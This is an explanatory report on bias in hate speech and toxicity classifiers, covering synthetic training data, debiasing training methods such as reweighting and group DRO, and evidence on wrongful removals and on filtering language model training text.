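Language models can also write the harmless examples that real datasets lack. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to produce 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. For each group, they collected 20 to 50 harmless sentences and a similar set of subtly toxic ones, and GPT-3 wrote more of each kind. Each group has about as many toxic as harmless statements, so the group's name should not predict the label. Only about 2% of the statements contain slurs or swearing.

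For 14,174 of the statements, the researchers combined GPT-3's word probabilities with a classifier's scores to choose each word. When GPT-3 was given harmless examples, this steered the text towards wording that the classifier scored as toxic, and when it was given toxic examples, towards wording scored as harmless. The resulting texts, such as harmless statements that a biased classifier would flag, are the most useful for training that classifier.

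Further training on a mixture of both kinds of statement raised HateBERT's AUC on three collections of human-written text from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67, and from 0.47 to 0.66. These gains are real, though the starting scores were poor, but the paper does not report false positive rates by group. The AUC could rise because the model detects more of the subtle hate, even if it still flags harmless statements about some groups.

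The labels are also less balanced than they seem, because they record whether GPT-3 was given toxic or harmless examples, not whether the statement it wrote was toxic. In a check of ordinary outputs, people agreed with 60 of 63 harmless labels but only 42 of 62 toxic ones. If that holds for the whole collection, nearly a third of the "toxic" statements about each group are harmless or ambiguous. Training a classifier on them would teach it the mistake that the dataset is meant to correct. When a classifier was used to steer GPT-3's output, people agreed with 58 of 63 harmless labels but only 25 of 62 toxic ones.

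Simple edits to existing posts may be a more efficient way to enlarge a dataset than generating new ones. In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2024) started with 1,000 social media posts and added up to 30,000 artificial ones. Edits such as replacing words with synonyms or deleting them at random raised the average F1 for the two labels from 0.773 to 0.799. The best set of generated texts reached 0.798, although people who checked a sample found none of it realistic. A mixture of both reached 0.805.

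Casula and Tonelli acknowledge that generated data can make a model rely more on identity terms. One possible reason is that they kept a generated text only if a classifier trained on the original 1,000 posts agreed with its intended label. If that classifier wrongly flags a harmless sentence such as "My gay neighbours had us over for dinner", the filter discards it, removing the kind of example that could help correct the bias.

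Their results for individual groups don't show whether this happened. On HateCheck, the F1 score for hate against Muslims rose from 0.15 to 0.55 with simple edits and 0.61 with the best mixture. The first model clearly missed most of the hate, so a model that simply flagged more sentences, hateful or not, would also have scored higher. More than two thirds of HateCheck is hateful, so flagging every sentence would give an F1 of about 0.81.

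More recent projects generate much more data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, used eight language models to write positive and negative monologues about 34 groups in the voices of 2,285 invented characters. They based some of the characters on hateful posts from the message board 4chan to make the hate more realistic. Six automated judges, including OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, then labelled the 791,283 texts, and a text counted as hateful if at least four judges labelled it hateful. The final training set has 67,452 texts, and half of the texts about each group are hateful.

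Further training on this set raised the average F1 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four hate speech datasets from 70.7 to 78.4. Four existing hate speech and toxicity detectors gained between 0.5 and 4.3 points. Training a very small language model on all 34 groups also worked better for each of 12 poorly detected groups than training it on that group alone, but the full set had more than thirty times as many texts. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) also reports better F1 scores from generated toxic text, with neutral texts from a language model guiding the generator.

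F1 scores show that generated data help find hate, but not whether the bias against harmless text has shrunk. Sen and colleagues' models also had higher F1 scores, yet they flagged more harmless tweets about women. For *PersonaHate*, false positive rates on harmless sentences about each of the 34 groups would show whether that bias shrank, but the paper's main results do not include them.

The automated labels matched the majority of human raters for 87% of a sample of 400 texts, which is good for this task. But Zhang and colleagues also tested the judges on posts from HateXplain, and the published precision, recall and accuracy imply that under the four-vote rule the judges labelled about a quarter of the harmless posts hateful. Balancing the dataset afterwards does not correct such errors, because a harmless text about a group still goes into the hateful half if four judges mislabel it.

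If developers use the resulting classifiers to filter or label the next round of data, these mistakes could build up. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies, whose fairness deteriorated before standard measures of model quality declined much.

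## Does changing the training method remove the bias?

No training method has removed the bias, although several have sharply reduced wrongful flags on simple test sentences. Training adjusts a model to minimize a number called the loss, which normally measures only how far the model's scores are from the labels. A developer can change the loss by adding a penalty for relying on a spurious cue or by making some examples count more than others.

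### Penalising the influence of listed words

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained a simple classifier on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. From its strongest cues they picked 25 group words, such as "muslim" and "black". They then measured how much each word affects the score of a BERT model:

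influence of a word = average of (score of the text − score with the word masked)

The average covers many versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the neighbouring words. It therefore reflects the effect of the word itself, not of the phrase it belongs to. The new loss penalises this influence, and α sets the strength of the penalty:

loss = label error + α × Σ (influence of each listed word)²

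"Black" can then hardly raise the score by itself, but it can still raise it in combination with the words around it. The researchers tested the models on Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times texts containing the listed words. They assumed the New York Times texts were harmless.

| Training | Harmless news texts flagged | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.2% | 69.9% | 66.8% |
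| Listed words deleted | 10.2% | 67.6% | 60.1% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 16.8% | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 9.9% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

Deleting the words worked about as well on news as the strong penalty, but the model then missed more hate. With the strong penalty, the model's lower precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 143 of the 1,214 harmless Gab posts, compared with 107 after ordinary training. Under the penalty, words such as "poisoned" and "rotting" gained influence, but so did "stayed" and "alive", so the model may have replaced some spurious cues with others. The weak penalty improved all three averages, though the model still flagged a sixth of the news texts.

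### Spreading the model's attention

A penalty on listed words depends on a complete list. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) removed "woman" and "women" from the list and applied the penalty to a misogyny detector. The average subgroup AUC on template sentences fell from 0.78 to 0.69, slightly below the 0.71 of a model with no correction.

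Their own method needs no list. BERT represents each word by mixing in information from the rest of the text, and attention weights set the share that each word contributes. Leaving out some averaging and rescaling, the spread of a word's weights *a* is their entropy:

H = −Σ *a* × ln *a*

For four words with equal weights of 0.25, H is 1.39. If one weight is 0.97 and the others are 0.01, H is only 0.17. The method rewards a wide spread for every word:

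loss = label error − α × (average entropy, summed over the model's layers)

A model trained to consider the whole sentence should be less likely to judge it by the word "girl" alone. With this training, the average BPSN AUC for template sentences rose from 0.67 to 0.75 on the misogyny tweets that Nozza and colleagues had used, and the F1 score on real tweets rose slightly. In Italian, the BPSN AUC was below 0.5, worse than chance, with or without the training.

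A higher AUC did not mean fewer wrongful flags. Based on estimates from the published F1 scores, the English detector flagged a little over half of the harmless template sentences with either kind of training, while the share of misogynous sentences it missed fell from about 25% to 14%. On another dataset, where 88% of the training tweets were hateful, the share of harmless template sentences flagged rose from roughly a quarter to more than 90%. These estimates are rough because the scores are averages over several runs, but they suggest that a site adopting this method would also have to choose a new threshold.

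Attention entropy can also help find cues that nobody listed in advance. In an ordinary misogyny detector, the words with the narrowest attention included "girls" and "stupid", but also "trying".

### Giving paired sentences the same score

Garg and colleagues penalise a model when swapping an identity term changes its output. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, compares logits instead of scores. The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), which is 0 for a score of 0.5, positive for higher scores and negative for lower ones. If *g(x)* is the logit of a text and *g(x′)* that of a version with another term, then:

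loss = label error + λ × Σ |*g(x)* − *g(x′)*|

The scores in this example are invented, λ is 1, and each pair's penalty counts once. The label error is −ln(score) for a toxic text and −ln(1 − score) for a harmless one.

| Pair | Scores | Label error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a gay man" and "I am a tall man", both harmless | 0.85 and 0.05 | 1.95 | 4.68 | 6.63 |
| The same pair | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
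| "That's so gay" (toxic) and "That's so straight" (harmless) | 0.90 and 0.05 | 0.16 | 5.14 | 5.30 |
| The same pair | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

For the first pair, the labels and the penalty both favour low scores for both sentences. The penalty alone would not ensure low scores, since it would also be zero if both sentences scored 0.85. For the second pair, scoring both sentences correctly gives a loss almost four times as high as scoring both at 0.5. If three harmless versions accompany the insult, the best shared score is 0.25, so a typical threshold would miss the insult.

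A smaller λ avoids this. When λ is below 0.5, the loss for the second pair is lowest at scores of 1 − λ and λ, which are 0.95 and 0.05 for a λ of 0.05. But a smaller λ also removes less of the bias. On harmless forum comments, the average change in score after a swap fell from 0.140 to 0.071 with a λ of 0.05 and to 0.007 with a λ of 1. Adding swapped copies to the training data, as Park, Shin and Fung did for gender, reduced the average change only to 0.127.

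The method hardly changed the AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments, but it made the model worse at catching toxic comments with identity terms. With a λ of 5, the model missed 83 of these that the uncorrected model had caught, and caught only 20 that the uncorrected model had missed. The method halved the difference between terms in the share of harmless comments correctly passed, but widened the difference in the share of abuse caught from 8 to 11 percentage points on average.

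Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not solve this. The average change in score on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The method makes the model's internal representations of the identity terms nearly alike, so it can't easily distinguish them in abusive comments either. The bias barely changed for identity terms left out of the training pairs. Their average change in score fell from 0.091 to 0.076 with the strongest penalty.

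### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

Dialect can't be changed by swapping a single word, so Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, instead tried to remove information about African American English (AAE) from the model. Their model's encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers. One classifier uses these numbers to predict abuse, and a second, the adversary, uses them to predict whether the tweet is in AAE. The dialect labels come from the detector that Blodgett and colleagues built.

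Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the adversary. The second adjusts the encoder and the abuse classifier to reduce this loss:

loss = α × label error + (1 − α) × (error of the adversary's output compared with 0.5)

An output of 0.5 means the adversary rates a tweet as equally likely to be in AAE or not. The researchers set α to 0.05 because larger values led to overfitting. They tested the models on AAE tweets with abuse labels and on 20,000 tweets by AAE users, which they assumed were harmless.

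| Training data | Test tweets | Wrongly labelled offensive: ordinary | Wrongly labelled offensive: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Labelled AAE tweets | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Tweets assumed harmless | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Hatebase | Labelled AAE tweets | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Hatebase | Tweets assumed harmless | 23.7% | 24.3% |

Overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point with each training set. The increase on labelled Hatebase tweets may be due to chance, because annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones. But the larger test shows no improvement for that training set either.

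The training hid the dialect only partly. The adversary's accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points, and further training sharply reduced the abuse classifier's accuracy. The likely reason, as with Zhou and colleagues' ensemble, is that a model has to use the dialect to reproduce the labels of raters who mistook it for abuse. Xia and colleagues' main results also cover only AAE tweets, so the improvement on the Founta data could mean that the model became more lenient towards everyone.

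### Counting some examples more than others

Instead of adding a penalty, a developer can change how much each training example contributes to the loss. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, give each text this weight:

weight = P(label) ÷ P(label | identity terms in the text)

In the full Wikipedia collection, 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. Each toxic comment containing "gay" gets a weight of 0.096 ÷ 0.574, or 0.17, and each harmless one gets 0.904 ÷ 0.426, or 2.12. The 498 toxic comments then count as 83 and the 370 harmless ones as 785, so the weighted toxic share falls to 9.6%. The researchers also accounted for length, as Dixon and colleagues did when they added Wikipedia passages.

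The table compares weighting with earlier methods that changed the data. For Wikipedia and forum comments, the earlier method added harmless texts, and for sexist tweets it swapped gendered words. The first three numeric columns give the false positive equality difference on template sentences.

| Training data | Ordinary | Data remedy | Weighting | AUC on ordinary texts: before weighting | AUC on ordinary texts: after weighting |
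|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 7.41 | 5.29 | 4.80 | 0.960 | 0.956 |
| Forum comments | 3.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.928 | 0.922 |
| Sexist tweets | 0.147 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.920 | 0.897 |

The first two Wikipedia figures are a tenth of those that Dixon and colleagues published, which supports the idea that the published figures were totals from ten training runs. Weighting reduced the average difference between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate from about 15 percentage points to just under 10.

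The forum result is the best in this group of studies. Wrongful flags on template sentences fell from 3.5% to 0.1%, and missed abuse fell from 6.8% to 6.1%. The researchers did not have to collect any new text.

The method assumes that, without prejudice in the data, comments about every group would be equally likely to be toxic. If people on a site attack gay people more than others, a model trained this way will underestimate the risk in comments about them. The method also assumes that the way a dataset was collected distorted only the link between labels and identity terms. This assumption fails if the data came from a search that brought in abuse about one television programme.

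### Training for the worst-served group

*WILDS* (2020) introduced CivilComments-WILDS, the usual benchmark for testing training methods on real comments, which are harder to classify than template sentences. The benchmark contains 450,000 of the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues had released.

The benchmark uses eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. It divides the comments that mention each identity into toxic and harmless groups, 16 in all. A comment can belong to several groups or to none. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest share of correct decisions in any of the 16. An error is a wrongful flag if the group is harmless and missed abuse if it is toxic.

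Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all comments, so errors on a small group matter little. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

loss = the largest average loss in any group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. In *WILDS*, ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

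Most of this gain did not require identity labels. Giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. Ordinary training had done worst at catching abuse, especially in toxic comments about smaller religions, and equal weighting made the model flag more comments. But average accuracy fell to 89.8%, or about 3,200 more errors on the 133,782 test comments. These were presumably wrongful flags, since the model was catching more abuse. Higher worst-group accuracy can therefore come with more of the wrongful flags that harmless comments about a group already receive.

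The results by identity show the problem. This model used a version of group DRO that balanced only toxic and harmless comments.

| Comments that mention | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 27.8% | 20.4% |
| White people | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| LGBTQ people | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Muslims | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Other religions | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Men | 11.6% | 24.9% |
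| Women | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Christians | 7.4% | 30.8% |

The model wrongly flagged comments about Black people almost four times as often as comments about Christians, but its worst result for any group came from missing abuse against Christians. When the researchers treated comments about Black people as a separate group in training, accuracy improved slightly on those comments but fell on some others, including harmless comments about LGBTQ people.

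Progress since then has been slow. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) reported a worst-group accuracy 4 points above the benchmark's best baseline. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent figure, 74.0%. Its method discourages a classifier from relying on differences between comments that have the same label but mention different groups. In the same comparison, ordinary training reached 63.7%, group DRO 70.6% and simple resampling 73.3%. The 0.7-point advantage over resampling is within the variation between runs. Average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.7%.

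Other recent results are slightly lower. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 58.6% for ordinary training, 69.0% for group DRO and 72.9% for the best method, LEIA, with an average accuracy of 90.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava reached about 72% with both BERT and RoBERTa by retraining only the last layer. The method from the 2025 study reached only about 67% in their test, where they built the groups from automatically detected cues instead of identity labels.

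Even with the best methods, at least a quarter of the decisions in the worst group are wrong. Some of those errors may be unavoidable if raters disagree more about certain groups. The worst group also differs between models. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the worst group was harmless comments about Black people, of which the tested model classified only 44.0% correctly.

Several methods don't need identity labels on all the training data. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. It reached 69.3%, about as high as group DRO. Like LEIA, it still needs identity labels on a smaller set of comments to choose the best settings.

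Concentrating on difficult examples is risky when some labels are wrong, because mislabelled examples also look difficult. On a benchmark of bird photographs, Jo and colleagues report that group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% when 30% of the training labels were flipped. Their own method, which compares examples with a small, correctly labelled set, fell only to 85.3%. If abuse labels for AAE are often wrong, group DRO could have the same problem with AAE texts.

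A training method that protects eight identities may not protect their combinations either. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added a toxic and a harmless group for each of the 28 pairs of identities, making 72 groups in all, and every method's worst-group accuracy fell.

### A separate threshold for each group

A site can also keep the same model and use a different threshold for each group, perhaps chosen so that every group has the same false positive rate. In the eight-text example used earlier to explain the AUC measures, no single threshold classifies every text correctly, but using 0.8 for the subgroup and 0.6 for the background does.

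This works only because the model scores every toxic comment above every harmless one within each group. If it doesn't, a higher threshold reduces wrongful flags but misses more abuse against the same people. The model in the table above wrongly flags 28% of harmless comments about Black people but also misses 20% of the toxic ones, and raising the threshold for those comments would increase that 20%.

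By Chouldechova's formula, equal false positive rates can also make flags less reliable for one set of comments than another when their toxic shares differ. If 28% of comments about a group and 8% of other comments are toxic, and a classifier has 70% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both sets, 84% of its flags are correct for the group but only 55% elsewhere. A site with these thresholds would remove some other comments while leaving up comments about the group that are more likely to be abusive. *WILDS* adds that equal error rates need not be fair if some groups' comments are harder to judge.

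Using a different threshold for each group also creates practical problems. The site has to identify the group in every new comment, which is fairly easy for explicit mentions but not for dialect. It also needs a rule for comments that mention several groups. If it always applies the most lenient threshold, a harasser can keep an insult from being removed by adding a mention of the group with that threshold.

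### Comparing the methods

The answers about missed abuse come from different tests, so they show the direction of the effect and not a ranking.

| Method | Needs terms or group labels? | Use for dialect | Effect on missed abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on listed words | A list of terms | Poor fit, since a list can't cover grammar | Slightly less on Gab |
| Attention spreading | Neither | Possible, but not tested on AAE | Less on English template sentences |
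| Logit pairing | A list of terms to swap | Would need matched sentences in two dialects | More in toxic comments with identity terms |
| Adversarial training | Dialect labels for training | Helped with one of two datasets | Not reported separately for AAE |
| Weighting | Identity terms or labels | Possible with dialect labels | Slightly less on template sentences |
| Group DRO | Group labels for training | Possible with dialect labels | Less in the worst group |
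| Group thresholds | The group of every new comment | Would need a dialect detector in daily use | More wherever the site raises the threshold |

For identity terms, weighting is a sensible first choice because it takes few extra resources, works with any model and did at least as well as adding text. Logit pairing gives more even scores, but it suits a general toxicity classifier better than a hate speech classifier, which needs the group word to recognise some hate speech.

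There is much less evidence for dialect. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) applied a form of reweighting to bias against AAE, so the approach can be used for dialect as well as identity terms. But the dialect detector's mistakes carry over into any method that uses dialect labels, and none of these methods corrects the labels that raters got wrong.

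## What follows when these classifiers are used on real text?

Most error rates for abuse classifiers come from researchers who ran a classifier on texts they had collected. Perspective's high scores for drag queens' tweets, for example, don't show that Twitter removed any of them. Proebsting and colleagues describe wrongly flagged text as suppressed speech, but they are inferring what a site would do with the flag. There is direct evidence of removals that users report and of damage to language models whose developers filter their text. There is very little evidence of what platforms' own classifiers remove.

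### Posts about experiences of racism

*People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (Lee, Gligoric and colleagues, 2024) came closer to real use by studying actual posts from a social network for neighbours. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent large language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. An earlier thesis on the same research, *Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023), compares these posts with ones about bad experiences unrelated to race.

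That comparison is useful because complaints of any kind tend to be angrier than posts about lost cats, and it rules out a general tendency to flag negative posts as the explanation for the gap. It doesn't show which cue triggers the flags, however. Someone describing a racist incident may name a group or repeat the insult, neither of which appears in a complaint about parking, and classifiers handle quoted hate badly. The five algorithms also come from several companies, so their flags show how such tools would treat these posts, not which posts the neighbourhood network removed.

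People also flagged the accounts of racism disproportionately. Handing the decision to users or moderators would therefore not remove the disparity, and a classifier trained on their decisions would probably learn it.

In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw that such a post had been suppressed thought worse of the community and their place in it. A count of wrongly removed posts misses this harm because it affects readers as well as authors.

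Lee and colleagues also reworded the guidelines people read before deciding what to flag, which reduced the silencing among both liberals and conservatives. It is doubtful that this would work on software, because an ordinary classifier doesn't take guidelines as input. Guard models do, but when Chance and Chang added a sentence permitting reclaimed slurs to one model's policy, the model also became more lenient towards hostile slurs.

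### Who says their posts were removed?

In 2021, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with" (*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*).

| Participants | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
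| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 12% |

Black participants lost accounts more often than white participants (16% against 10%). Their odds of losing content were 1.43 times those of white participants after adjustment for age, income, politics and other characteristics, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval was 0.99 to 2.06, so the data are consistent with anything from no difference to about double the odds.

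Similar rates can have different causes. In a second survey, 207 people who were conservative, transgender or Black described what they had lost. Of the 70 conservatives, 14 had posted what the researchers judged to be plainly false information, compared with 3 of the 100 Black participants. Eleven Black participants had lost posts about racism or racial justice, compared with one conservative. Of the 66 transgender participants, 14 had lost content as "adult" although it seemed to follow the rules, including one person's videos of cats. The researchers relied on the participants' descriptions and could not see most of the posts. They state that they are all politically liberal.

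Many of these mistakes involve pictures, so a text classifier cannot have caused them. Only 3 of the 207 people described having a post removed for a slur they had applied to themselves, and 11 described having one removed for swearing. These cases are closest to the errors that laboratory tests measure.

The survey doesn't separate removals by classifiers from removals by people. Participants attributed 68% of content removals to the platform, which could mean software, an employee, or an employee acting on another user's complaint. They attributed 23% to users acting as moderators, and some were unsure. The analysis also didn't adjust for how much each person posted, and people who post more have more content that could be removed.

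The survey is good evidence that transgender and Black users report more removals of certain kinds, but it can't confirm that the removals happened or were mistakes. DSA Observatory's *Disparate Content Moderation* (2023) therefore overstates the survey's strength when it cites it as part of the "clear evidence" that over-removal disproportionately harms groups such as Black people.

Research inside Facebook came closer than the survey to measuring a classifier's effect on users, because it concerned automated decisions about real accounts. Citing a press report, Haimson and colleagues write that Facebook researchers examined a proposed automated moderation system for Instagram in 2019. Under its rules, Black users were 50% more likely than white users to have their accounts disabled automatically. Managers stopped the research, and the company later introduced similar rules without testing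 them for racial bias. Like the comparisons of unlabelled tweets in African American English (AAE), the 50% figure does not separate wrongful removals from justified ones.

Users also change how they write. According to another press report that Haimson and colleagues cite, Black activists on Facebook disguised posts about racism with slang, emojis and hashtags, and kept back-up accounts in case they lost their main ones. Counts of removals don't include posts that users rewrote or never sent.

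### Language models built with toxicity filters

The effect on language models is easier to measure, because researchers can compare the same model with and without a filter. Developers use toxicity classifiers to delete documents from the training text, to steer which words a model generates, or to block its finished output.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then trained it again on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These filters kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Only about 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or higher, so at least 96% of what even the mildest filter removed scored below 0.5.

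The researchers measured how well each model predicted other texts. A model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to every possible next piece, called a token (a word or part of one). Its loss on a text of *n* tokens is:

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

With the strictest filter, the model's loss (lower is better) rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be. The model trained on filtered text performed about as well as one a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. Some of this decline may come from having less training data, although the researchers saw no sign of overfitting.

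Filtering worsened predictions more for some groups than for others, and a smaller training set doesn't explain the difference. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering worsened predictions more for text about women. Among the ethnic groups, the unfiltered model did best on text about Hispanic Americans, but filtering caused the largest decline there. The filter created these gaps, whereas for AAE it widened an existing one, since the unfiltered model's loss was already 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned ones.

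C4's makers had already filtered it with a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs. Unlike a classifier, a word list can't learn that a dialect or the word "gay" tends to accompany abuse. But it deletes every document that contains a listed word, even if the word is used harmlessly, so it can still remove more writing by people who use such words in friendly talk. Welbl and colleagues cite a study by Dodge and others that found AAE in only 0.07% of C4's documents. That figure alone doesn't show how much AAE the list removed, since AAE may have been rare on the original web pages too.

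Other methods detoxify a model after it has been trained. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four of them to GPT-2, an early language model. One trained it further on harmless comments, two steered its choice of each word away from toxicity, and one generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. The test texts included harmless tweets in AAE and versions with the same content in white-aligned English.

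Xu and colleagues report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets mentioning minority groups. The other method had adjustable strength. Perplexity was about three times as high for AAE as for white-aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times as high with strong steering. The corresponding gap in loss grew from about 1.1 to 6.0, which looks less dramatic but is still a very large deterioration.

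Crowdworkers then compared the altered models' continuations of 50 tweet openings in each dialect with the original GPT-2's. All four methods made the output less toxic but also worse, especially after AAE openings, where every altered model tended to change the subject. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering barely affected how grammatical, comprehensible or consistent people judged the output to be. The two results are compatible because Welbl's raters saw continuations of general web text, not AAE.

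A small change in loss doesn't prove that a filter on finished output is harmless either. Suppose a filter lets through only 1% of texts about women and all other texts. The probability of each text about women is then at least a hundredth of what it was, so the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens rises by at most ln(100)/*n*. For 100 tokens that is 0.046, which looks negligible, even though the system now produces such texts up to a hundred times less often.

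Classifier errors also distort measurements of how well filtering reduces toxicity. When a model was trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30% of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". After strong filtering had removed the plainly toxic outputs, human raters judged most of the remaining very high-scoring ones harmless. A developer who keeps filtering until the scores approach zero may therefore remove more harmless mentions of gay people while barely reducing toxicity.

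The same happened with dialect. The filtered model produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic for 22% of AAE tweets used as openings, compared with 14% of white-aligned tweets. Human raters found no such gap. Their average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large as the ratings.

These models are small and old, so the effects may not be the same size in current systems. But the classifier in the more recent Dolma filter still flagged 8% of harmless examples of queer slang.

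### The cost of sparing harmless posts

With a higher threshold, a classifier flags fewer harmless posts but misses more abuse of the same people. The example below uses invented rates for 10,000 posts that mention gay people, 1,000 of which are abusive.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Share of abuse caught | Harmless posts flagged | Abusive posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20% | 75% | 1,800 | 250 |
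| 0.8 | 8% | 55% | 720 | 450 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 30% | 180 | 700 |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 spares 1,080 harmless posts and lets through 200 abusive ones, or 5.4 harmless posts for each abusive one. The next step, to 0.9, spares only 2.2. If *p* is the share of posts that are abusive, the exchange rate is:

harmless posts spared per extra abusive post = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (fall in false positive rate) ÷ (fall in share of abuse caught)

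When abuse is common, raising the same classifier's threshold spares far fewer harmless posts for each abusive one let through. In Borkan and colleagues' collection, raters judged 28% of the forum comments about gay and lesbian people to be toxic. At that rate, the first step spares 1.5 harmless posts for each abusive one let through, and the second spares only 0.6. A threshold that suits a forum with little abuse can therefore be far too lenient for one with a lot.

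There is no formula for how many harmless posts a platform should be willing to remove to catch one abusive post. Someone whose post is wrongly removed may lose a joke or, after several removals, an account. A missed insult may be trivial, but a missed threat may drive its target off the site, silencing that person too.

Human review can improve the tradeoff between wrongful removals and missed posts. Suppose the site removes posts that score above 0.9 and sends those between 0.7 and 0.9 to moderators, who would have to read 2,070 posts, 1,620 of them harmless. If they made no mistakes, the site would wrongly remove 180 posts and miss 250. Real moderators will make mistakes, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that these may fall disproportionately on people who describe racism.

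### What platforms publish

To calculate these rates for a real platform, researchers would need to know how many harmless and abusive posts each group wrote, and how many of each the software removed. Companies have tended to publish other figures. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, reported in 2021 that of the hate speech Facebook removed, its systems had acted on 97% before any user flagged it. This figure measures how the company found the posts, not whether it was right to remove them. It could still be 97% if 400 of every 1,000 removals were mistakes.

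Meta's figures for late 2025 estimate the share of removals that were correct, but they combine all types of violation and all users. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. This breakdown could reveal worse performance in Polish than in English, but it would not show worse performance in AAE, because AAE would count as English.

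Figures on successful appeals don't show how many posts a platform wrongly removes from each group. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups and restores 80% of those that are appealed. If members of one group appeal 40% of the removals and members of the other appeal 10%, the platform restores 320 posts for the first group and 80 for the second. The second group then appears to suffer a quarter as many mistakes, only because its members appeal less often.

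Some error figures are public only because an insider leaked them. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, cite documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen that showed mistakes by Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that argued in 2020 that automated moderation should be transparent and easy to appeal.

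Outsiders can't easily reconstruct the missing figures. In *(In)visible moderation*, Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2024) note that the processes behind removals are largely invisible, and they observed communities on Reddit and Twitch instead. Anyone who collects posts from a public page sees only those that weren't removed. If a classifier has already deleted the harmless AAE posts it scored highest, a test on the remaining posts will underestimate its false positive rate.

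A platform could run its live system on matched harmless sentences and report how many it would remove. This would provide better evidence without recording anyone's race or sexuality. Outside researchers can run the same test on a commercial moderation service, but not on a private classifier whose scores and thresholds they never see.
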